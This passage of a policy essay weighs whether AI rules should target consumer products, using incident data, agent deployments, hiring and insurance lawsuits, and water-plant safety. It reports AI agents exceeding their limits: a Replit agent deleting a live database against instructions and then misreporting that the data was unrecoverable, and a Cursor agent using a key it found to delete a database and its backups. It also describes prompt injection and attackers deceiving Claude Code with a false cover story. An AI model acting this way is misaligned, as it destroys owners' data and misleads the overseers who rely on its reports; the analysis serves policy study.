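A better explanation of the Grok case is that public products are open to people who want to do harm. Anyone can sign up for a typical consumer service, often under a false name, while a supplier with a few business customers can check who they are. In 2024 Salesforce also called consumer AI "more prone to misuse", but it cited the breadth of possible uses, not anonymity. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly once X restricted the feature to paying users. That fits this explanation, though any limit that shut out most users would probably have had the same effect.

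Anthropic acted on this kind of reasoning in April 2026. It judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier models that the public should not have it yet. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Since attackers and defenders can use the same ability, giving defenders a head start was a sensible use of restricted access.

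The restriction did not last long for models of this class. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, partly replacing checks on who users were with safeguards that checked their requests and sent some to a weaker model.

Mythos Preview shows that limiting access can reduce misuse, but most businesses could not use the model either. The useful distinction was between users Anthropic had vetted and users it had not. Business tools can also reach unvetted users, because many suppliers sell them online to anyone with a payment card. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. A rule limited to consumer products could miss such misuse, while one based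 on whether strangers can get access would cover it.

Misuse is also not mainly a danger to consumers. A criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers harms patients who may never have used a chatbot. Babwah Brennen and colleagues place some of the most extreme risks, such as the use of AI to devise biological or nuclear weapons, outside the scope of consumer protection.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

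The evidence so far leaves little doubt that consumer products can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous than other deployments. A database of AI incidents is the obvious place to look for a comparison.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone and groups the reports, mostly news articles, by event. The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to find and sort incidents in news coverage. Readers can use both to learn that a type of harm has happened, and often how. A company building a companion chatbot, for example, can learn of an earlier mistake from just one well-documented case and avoid repeating it.

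The number of entries is less reliable evidence, because journalists hear about some failures much more often than others. A user of a public chatbot can post a screenshot, and a well-known brand makes the story worth printing. When an agent deletes a company's records, the company may be the only witness and has good reason to keep quiet. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved in the decision.

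Counting failures from news reports can mislead if journalists report a larger share of consumer failures than business failures. Suppose business deployments cause 2,000 failures in a year and consumer products cause 1,000. If journalists report one in every 100 business failures and one in every ten consumer failures, a database built on their articles will contain 20 business failures and 100 consumer failures. Consumer products will appear to cause five times as many failures as business deployments, although they cause half as many.

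Lawsuits have the same bias, since people cannot sue over a system they don't know about. But consumer harm goes unreported too, because conversations with chatbots are private and a user's family may never see them. Both kinds of harm are surely undercounted, and the incident data cannot show which is undercounted more.

The counts also ignore the size of each incident. A database that groups reports by event may record the Grok images as a single incident, giving millions of pictures the same weight as one bad answer from a shop's chatbot. Even a complete count would have to be divided by the number of users or deployments to show how common failures are. Thirty-three lawsuits are very few for 800 million weekly users, but a handful of failures would be alarming if only fifty companies ran the kind of system that failed. Businesses rarely have to tell anyone how many AI systems they run,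 so the failure rate of those systems often can't be calculated.

Requiring companies to report failures would solve only part of this problem. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so it does not have to rely on newspapers. But it warns that its crash counts cannot show which company's cars are safer, because they do not account for how many vehicles are on the road or how far they drive. A count of AI failures would also need to be accompanied by figures on use.

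## Agents at work in companies: can businesses control what they deploy?

The premise that companies can control the AI they deploy was easiest to accept when business AI mostly wrote drafts. An employee read each draft before anything happened, so a company that could manage its employees could largely manage the software too. Agents carry out many steps without that review. For the premise to hold now, companies must be able to control software that acts on its own, often on the systems that keep the business running.

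### How an agent turns a mistake into damage

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone believes it or copies it somewhere. An agent also produces text, but other software runs part of that text as commands. Suppose a company asks the coding agent from the test cases to find out why a sales report has the wrong totals.

The agent first needs credentials, the passwords or keys that let software into a system. These often give it more access than the task requires, because working out exact permissions for each task takes time. The agent may also find other credentials in the files it reads, including some that nobody meant to give it.

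When an agent works on a live database, a wrong command takes effect at once. A programmer who asked a chatbot for the same command could at least read it before running it.

To find the fault, the agent may read error logs, customers' emails and web pages, some written by strangers. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email may get the agent to follow them using the company's credentials. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and developers have made it harder but have not eliminated it.

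People can also manipulate an agent through ordinary persuasion. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic's Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. The losses were small and newer models may be harder to fool, but the agent had a budget and took suggestions from anyone who talked to it.

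Finally, the agent may finish before anyone looks. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code did this. Few people could notice the problem, understand it and stop the program in that time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that agents have more room to misread what users want because they act with less human oversight.

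### What one error in 10,000 means

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. It will make one error a day on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of days will have none and about 26% will have two or more.

How much harm those errors do depends on what the company allows the agent to do. If it can only suggest changes to documents, the company gets about 365 typing mistakes a year. If it can also delete records, one of those 365 errors may be the loss of a database, even though the model is just as accurate as before.

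For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that an agent takes through other software, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, about 80 of the 10,000 daily actions would be irreversible. If errors were as common among those 80 as among the rest, the agent would make an irreversible mistake about once every 125 days, and 1,000 companies each running such an agent would together see about eight a day. Most would be minor, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

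The assumption that errors are spread evenly across actions could be wrong in either direction. An agent may be more careful with deletions than with spelling. But a single misjudgement can also spoil a long run of actions, as when an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and damages it with commands that would have been right for the copy.

Checking every action at this pace is impractical. At ten seconds an action, 10,000 checks would take almost 28 hours, or between three and four people working full days to find one error. Even at Anthropic, non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Checking only the 80 irreversible actions would take about 13 minutes. So a company can keep control of a busy agent with modest effort, provided it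 knows which actions are irreversible and has software that holds them for approval.

### How much businesses hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the most detailed public comparison of business and consumer use. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its website and apps, and a million exchanges from its API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples date from November 2025. Anthropic treats the Claude.ai sample as mostly consumer use and the API sample as mostly business use.

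| Measure | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Use for work | 74% | 46% |
| Automated use, in which the model does the task with little input from the user | About 75% | 45% |
| Tasks handed over with almost no back-and-forth (part of automated use) | 64% | 32% |
| Tasks completed successfully, in Claude's own assessment | 49% | 67% |

Businesses therefore handed over whole tasks much more often than consumers did. The gap was about as wide in Anthropic's September 2025 edition, where 77% of business use was automated, compared with about half of Claude.ai use. The success figures are harder to interpret because the API sample contains only single exchanges, while a Claude.ai conversation gives the user several chances to correct mistakes. The figures don't show that half of business deployments fail.

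A company can automate a task completely while leaving the model very little to decide, as when it sends 50,000 paragraphs for translation. Anthropic rated how much decision-making users left to Claude and found that Claude.ai users left it more on average than API customers did. The data therefore partly support both sides, since people are less involved in business use but the typical business task is narrower.

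The comparison is less clear in later editions. In Anthropic's March 2026 edition, which uses February data, automation in API traffic had fallen sharply. But Claude Code had grown to a large share of that traffic, and it splits programming work into many small calls, so the fall may partly reflect how the work is recorded.

Anthropic's June 2026 edition, the newest, compares products instead of types of customer. On a five-point scale, people gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. Much of the gap remained when the model was the same, so the product itself seems to encourage delegation. Since both individuals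 and companies use Claude Code, the type of customer may matter less than what the product can do.

### Five data losses and outages

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the data. His ban on changes was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

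A year later, another developer lost data because the same separation was missing. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (“The database is destroyed. I am to blame”), reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. One supplier's better default settings don't protect people who use other tools.

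An agent in the code editor Cursor wiped the database of PocketOS, a start-up, in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key to the company's cloud account, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups as well. Smith's account is second-hand and appeared on a site for programmers, so these details are less certain than the loss itself. If they are right, PocketOS never decided to give the agent access to its database, and the backups offered little protection because the same key gave access to them.

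The companies involved in two other cases deny that AI was to blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes that interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025. The tool had reportedly decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool could have done the same. It said the interruption had affected one service in one region, and that it had since required a second person's review for access to live systems.

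Amazon's explanation may mean that Kiro wasn't at fault, but it doesn't support the competence premise, which is about the people who deploy AI. A competent deployer should set access controls correctly, and few companies have more expertise in this than Amazon.

The other disputed case involves a Swedish television series. In October 2026, a month before the premiere, the broadcaster TV4 postponed its version of *The Challenge* until the following year. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"), sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had let an AI agent into the server that held the finished programmes, and that the agent had erased many hundreds of days' work. TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. After an investigation it blamed "the human factor" and not AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly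 deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports the denial. A backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

TV4 has seen the evidence but has a reputation to protect, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. The case is good evidence that a company can discover too late that its backup doesn't work, but we can learn little from it about agents.

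Like the incident databases, such stories can't show how common these failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents doing damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells protection against that kind of damage. The cases are more useful for showing what causes the failures. In the three clearest ones, the agent had access to something it didn't need, and no separate safeguard kept a bad decision from affecting the data.

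### How organisations supervise the AI they buy

A study of the Australian government shows in more detail how organisations manage a product they did not build. For *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, Lamchek and Trieu (2026) interviewed 14 people in May and June 2024 at two large government units that were trying out Microsoft Copilot. Copilot drafts emails, summarises meetings and answers questions from an organisation's own documents. Thirteen of the 14 used it, and ten also helped manage its risks.

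The agencies could not inspect or change how Copilot worked, so they concentrated on how their staff used it. They tested whether it would fit safely into their computer systems, trained users with Microsoft's material, and relied on Microsoft's guarantee that it would store their data securely and not train its models on it without permission. After that, safety depended mainly on employees checking what Copilot wrote. No interviewee mentioned a safeguard that was anyone else's job, and it wasn't clear whether Microsoft had needed to show that it met any particular security standard before the trial.

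Most interviewees thought the risk of false information was low, because they could compare a summary with the original document or recording. They were probably right about those tasks. But some described how checking could fail, since a long recording takes a lot of work to review, and a convincing but invented answer to a technical question can mislead someone who doesn't know enough to test it. One interviewee suggested that an official facing hundreds of emails a day might send Copilot's replies without reading them.

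Lamchek and Trieu also compare Copilot with an ordinary search, in which a person uses judgement to choose the search terms, pick among the results and read the pages. With an AI answer, the person instead makes a single check at the end.

The access controls were also imperfect. Copilot showed employees only documents they had permission to open, but some sensitive files that staff had created before the trial lacked the required security. Testing found many of these files but missed others, which Copilot made easier to find. An agent with the same access could also alter or send them.

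Fourteen interviews at two sites in 2024 can't represent organisations in general, and government agencies may be more cautious than companies or slower to learn. Copilot has also changed since then. But the study concerned a product that mostly wrote drafts, which are relatively easy for people to check. Agents are harder to check because they do more and leave less time for review.

Anthropic's figures on agents are more encouraging. In its sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% showed some human involvement. Claude classified the calls and could not see every check in customers' own software, so the true figures may be higher. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

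People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is a sensible way to supervise work that takes several minutes, but it would not have prevented the loss of a database in nine seconds.

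Monitoring an agent also depends on accurate reports from it. If a report leaves out a problem that blocked the work, such as a missing file, a manager who reads only the report could wrongly think the job is complete. In the Replit case, a user who believed the agent's report would have given up on data that could be restored.

Supervision may get harder as companies reorganise their work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. The study covered only Anthropic's customers and was not about security. But a company that hires fewer people to do a task may eventually have fewer employees who can tell when an agent has done it badly.

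According to Gardhouse and colleagues, control is also difficult because no single company sees the whole system. One firm trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each has information the others lack. BSA is right that the deploying company usually knows most about the setting and hears the complaints, but it may know little about how the model behaves when a task goes wrong.

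### When someone else bears the loss

The strongest argument that businesses can control what they deploy is that they have managed dangerous software and fallible employees for decades. They restrict access, keep backups, negotiate contracts and buy insurance, and they have a direct interest in protecting their own property. The incidents partly support this argument. Replit and Amazon both tightened their controls afterwards, and PocketOS had reason to protect its database without a regulator telling it to. Consumers have far fewer of these protections, as the case of the hobbyist with a personal agent shows.

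But these safeguards don't all work equally well for everyone a failure might hurt.

| Safeguard | When the loss falls on the company | When it falls on others |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | They limit the damage, and the company gains the full benefit of strict settings | They limit the damage just as well, but the company pays for strictness that mostly benefits other people |
| Backups | They restore lost records if the agent can't reach them and someone has tested them | They restore customers' records too, but can't recall a leaked file or undo a decision that someone has acted on |
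| Contracts | The company may recover money from its supplier, often only up to a fixed limit | Customers may have a claim, but third parties have no contract to enforce |
| Insurance | It can pay for repairs and lost business | Liability cover can pay people who prove a claim, unless the policy excludes AI |
| Self-interest | Strong, because the company feels the loss directly | Weaker, and weakest when victims can't trace the harm to the company |

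Self-interest may not be enough to make a company control its agents, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent saves a company $100,000 a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a $20 million loss, of which the company would bear $2 million and outsiders $18 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, but the company's share is only $20,000. A system that holds risky actions for approval would remove the danger for $50,000 a year. That is less than the total expected loss but more than the company's share, so the company has a financial reason to run the agent without the system.

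A company in this position may understand the risk and still consider only its own costs, so better expertise alone would not solve the problem. The law can change this by making the company pay for harm to others, as data protection fines and negligence claims already do to some extent. But fines and claims work only if someone discovers the harm and can prove its cause, and a company can't pay out more than it has.

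Insurers could help by charging more to cover badly controlled agents, but they can also refuse to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone else or damages their property. A company with such an exclusion has more reason to be careful, because it must pay any excluded claim itself, but it may not be able to afford to compensate its victims.

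Lamchek and Trieu found a small example of a risk that falls on outsiders. One Australian agency had experimented with using Copilot for a "first pass" over job applicants' CVs, to check how well each met the selection criteria. If Copilot misreads a CV, the applicant loses the chance of a job and the agency may never notice. A poor meeting summary, by contrast, wastes the time of officials who were there and can correct it.

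## Harm to people who never use the system: back-office decisions and essential services

The premise that harm from a business deployment stays with parties who have a contract roughly holds when a company's own AI agent wipes its database. It holds much less well when the people harmed are job applicants, hospital patients or households that drink tap water. They usually have no contract with the AI's supplier, and often don't know that anyone is using it.

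### Why a contract does not protect outsiders

In the earlier example, the company with a risky agent had no financial reason to buy a $50,000 safeguard because its own share of the expected loss was only $20,000 a year. Suppose the company now negotiates with the agent's supplier over who should pay. They might split the $20,000, or put all of it on the supplier, who knows the software best. Whatever they agree, their combined share is still $20,000, so together they have no more reason to buy the safeguard than the company had alone. The other $180,000 a year falls on people who took no part in the negotiation.

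The outsiders could come out well ahead by paying for the safeguard themselves, but arranging this would be hard. They don't know they will be affected until the failure happens, there may be thousands of them, and each would rather let the others pay. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient arrangement whichever side the law held responsible, but he knew that bargaining is often expensive.

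Contracts become more useful when the law lets outsiders claim compensation, because a company facing such claims will want its supplier to promise to cover them. But neither company has a financial reason to worry about losses that outsiders can't recover. So containing the harm depends less on contracts than on whether injured outsiders have a legal claim, know they have one and can prove it.

### Job applicants and hiring software

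The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard each of these can be. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, much of it for managing staff and hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three Workday features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Each employer decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs allege that the software picks up employers' biases and learns from flawed data, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

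Workday's customers are employers, so the court first had to decide whether an applicant could sue the company. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' legal "agent", someone who acts on their behalf, because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Applicants may therefore have a claim under discrimination law even though they have none under contract law.

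In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal bar at that stage is low. More than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent wider groups, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants". These numbers count people who might have a claim, whether or not the software harmed them. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

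Workday answers that it is a software vendor and that recruiters and hiring managers, not Workday, choose whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim. According to HR Dive, it has also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let applicants challenge a practice merely because it affects older people more. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and reject the wider groups. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

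Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the software's effect. People joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the software made rejection much more likely. A proper test would compare how often each kind of employer rejected older and younger applicants. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' own expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

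These gaps weaken both the plaintiffs' case, which they have to prove, and the containment premise. An applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether the employer had switched on a scoring feature. Almost four years after Mobley sued, Bot Mutiny could not determine from Workday's latest filings whether the software had scored any particular applicant.

### Patients whose insurer stops paying

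People with health insurance are in a better position than job applicants because they have a contract with the company that makes the decision. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows how much that contract helps. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which provide government-funded health benefits to older Americans through private insurers.

The dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool for patients who move from hospital to a nursing facility. It uses past cases to estimate how long a patient will stay and what help they will need afterwards. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the estimate to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the insurer should keep paying. A coordinator can approve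 more care but can't refuse it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who, the company says, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

The plaintiffs, however, allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and that some patients had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care. The original complaint also alleged that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected length.

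Both accounts could be partly true, because a tool can influence outcomes without deciding anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient needs 35 days of care. If the tool correctly predicts 35 days, the coordinator schedules one review, on day 28. If it predicts 14, the coordinator schedules reviews on days 14, 21 and 28. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending the payments, the patient's risk of losing them too early is 10% with the accurate prediction but about 27% with the short one, even if the physicians never see either prediction. A rule based only on who signs the refusal would miss this effect.

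In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The two that survived depend on plan documents in which the insurer said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a defence based on the principle that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known for more than two years that they were claiming to have overpaid for their insurance.

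The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealth and lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 14, 2019. Nobody has yet established how many people that is, but UnitedHealth has agreed to produce figures on how many notices it issued to end coverage, which should help.

So the contract gave these patients limited protection. They can ask the court whether people made the decisions, as the documents promised, but not whether the decisions were medically right. If the insurer had promised less, even those claims might have failed. Patients can also appeal a refusal through Medicare. This is probably more useful to someone who needs care now, but a sick person or a relative has to act quickly.

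### A wrong dose in a water plant

A rejected applicant or patient at least knows they were refused something, but people who drink tap water may not notice a failure at the water plant until they fall ill. Water plants, power stations and railways run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. In these systems too, the harm AI can do depends largely on what it is authorized to do.

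Suppose dirt on a chlorine sensor makes its readings too low, so the AI in a water plant wrongly calculates that the dose should rise from 2 milligrams per litre to 20.

If the AI only advises, an operator sees its recommendation and can test a sample by hand, find the dirty sensor and leave the dose alone. The public is at risk only if the operator makes the same mistake, which is more likely if the AI has been right for months and the operator has stopped checking. This kind of human check seems to have worked in Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021, although no AI was involved. An operator saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and immediately changed it back. Accounts differ on whether an intruder or an employee had raised it, and officials said other checks would have caught the problem before the water reached homes.

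If the AI can adjust the dose itself, but a separate controller keeps it between 1 and 4 milligrams, the dose rises to 4 and goes no higher. The water may taste of chlorine, but the staff have time to look for the cause. Fixed limits protect less well against the opposite mistake, because limits wide enough for all conditions include some doses that are wrong on a given day. If the sensor reads too high, the AI may cut the dose to 1, which could be enough on most days but too little after heavy rain has washed dirt into the reservoir.

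Finally, suppose the AI can also override the safety system, which has its own sensor and shuts off the pump when chlorine is too high. The AI relies on the dirty sensor, so it treats the shutdown as a false alarm and restarts the pump. The same mistake has now caused the overdose and disabled the protection against it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI orders a dangerous dose once in 1,000 days and a separate safety system fails to stop one in every 1,000 of those doses. The public would then receive a dangerous dose about once in a million days, or roughly 2,700 years. If the AI overrides the safety system whenever it makes this mistake, the public would receive one about every 1,000 days, or less than three years.

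### What security agencies ask operators to do

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* deals with this kind of deployment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, and they published it on December 3, 2025.

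The agencies distinguish between passive AI, which makes recommendations, and active AI, which directly influences the controls. They warn that problems with active AI "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise operators to limit active control unless a person is involved, and to use safety thresholds or a second sensor to prompt the person to step in. In the water plant, a second sensor would have exposed the dirty one. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

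Much of the other advice is ordinary engineering caution. Operators should:

- ask whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI
- test the AI away from live equipment first
- keep a list of every AI component, and log what goes into it and comes out
- return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly
- send data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection to the control network
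- make sure staff can still run the equipment without it

The agencies also address AI built into other products. Some control devices now come with AI, which may need an internet connection to work. An operator could therefore start using AI by replacing an old part, without deciding to adopt it. The agencies tell operators to require suppliers to disclose such features and let customers turn them off. This is also a problem for the competence premise, because a company can't supervise AI it doesn't know it has.

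According to CISA and its partners, the AI used close to the equipment is usually a predictive model, while language models are mostly used in business offices. That division may not last, because the agencies expect more sophisticated devices that can modify controls.

All of this advice is voluntary. Anthropic has similar rules on physical equipment that are binding, but only on customers who use its models. The agencies also admit that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure.

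### Failures on record

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional generator rather than past accidents, so the guidance doesn't show how often AI has failed in power or water. Some AI failures in transport and health care are well documented.

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was carrying no passengers, and Herzberg was a third party. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone, which the board named as the probable cause. With the braking off and the driver distracted, nothing independent remained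 to correct the software's mistake.

The health care example involves AI that only advises hospital staff. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis warning tool developed by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In about 38,000 hospital stays, the tool missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alarms for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the findings. The study didn't show that anyone died because of the missed cases, since doctors may have recognised sepsis without the tool. But staff who get frequent false alarms can start to ignore real ones.

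Both cases are old, and today's systems may be much better or worse.

### Deciding whether AI was to blame

After the Uber crash, federal investigators examined the car's records and published what they found. Without that kind of investigation, outsiders may be unable to tell whether AI played a part in a failure. A series of outages in November 2026 left them with this uncertainty.

The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of failures within one week. On November 11, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, kept flights on the ground for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. On November 16, a software bug delayed payments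 at JPMorgan Chase. The next day, Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, though conspiracy theories spread on social media. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said its outage did not stem from AI or agents. The companies have reputations to protect, but they know their own systems best, and nobody has produced evidence that contradicts their accounts. News coverage may also explain some of the apparent pattern, since a sign-in problem at a hotel chain would probably have attracted less attention in another month.

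The NSA's outage has an indirect link to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites worldwide, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this had caused some systems to "not come back up" and that the same thing had happened at the NSA. The agency said the network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. Both statements can be true if the maintenance included installing the fixes.

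It isn't obvious whether this should count as harm from AI. The AI did something useful, and the network that failed need not have been running any AI. Without AI, the NSA might not have been installing those corrections that day, but attackers might have found the flaws first. If one regulator counts such cases and another doesn't, their totals for "AI incidents" won't be comparable. A good reporting form would therefore record whether AI made the change that caused the failure, recommended it, found the flaw that prompted it, or had no known role.

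The halted flights also show how much a behind-the-scenes failure can harm outsiders, although AI had no known role in this one. The stranded passengers had not chosen the FAA's network and had no contract for its use.

The role of AI is also disputed in a much graver case, the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people instead. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former officials say that AI-supported systems in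 the war largely worked as programmed.

### Where safety regulators' powers reach AI

A supporter of the consumer-facing proxy can reply that a general AI law should concentrate on chatbots because water, power, transport and health care already have safety regulators. This argument is better than the containment premise because it doesn't depend on contracts protecting outsiders. Its strength depends on what each regulator can do, as some American examples show.

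| Field | What existing powers cover | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits contaminants and disinfectants, whatever caused a breach | The EPA does not approve plants' control software in advance |
| Electricity | Mandatory reliability and cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid and larger power stations | Most local distribution networks fall outside them |
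| Cars | The road safety regulator can order recalls | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, with no federal approval before sale |
| Medical software | The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI that counts as a medical device | Some software that advises doctors does not count, and neither does administrative software |
| Medicare Advantage | The federal Medicare agency regulates how insurers review care | Patients have few other claims, because the Medicare Act overrides most of them |
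| Hiring | Discrimination law covers decisions that involve software | No federal agency approves hiring software before employers use it |

Rules that limit outcomes apply to AI even if they never mention it. A utility that puts too much chlorine in the water breaks the limit whether the cause was a person, a faulty valve or a model. Such rules leave engineers free to choose the safest method, but they work best for failures that are frequent and small enough to correct. For rare disasters, a regulator needs to inspect the controls beforehand, which requires legal power and people who understand the software.

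Regulators don't always have that power. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during their regular inspections. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the order in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The agency couldn't keep a requirement to check for ordinary hacking risks, so it can't easily require states to check whether a model can override a safety system.

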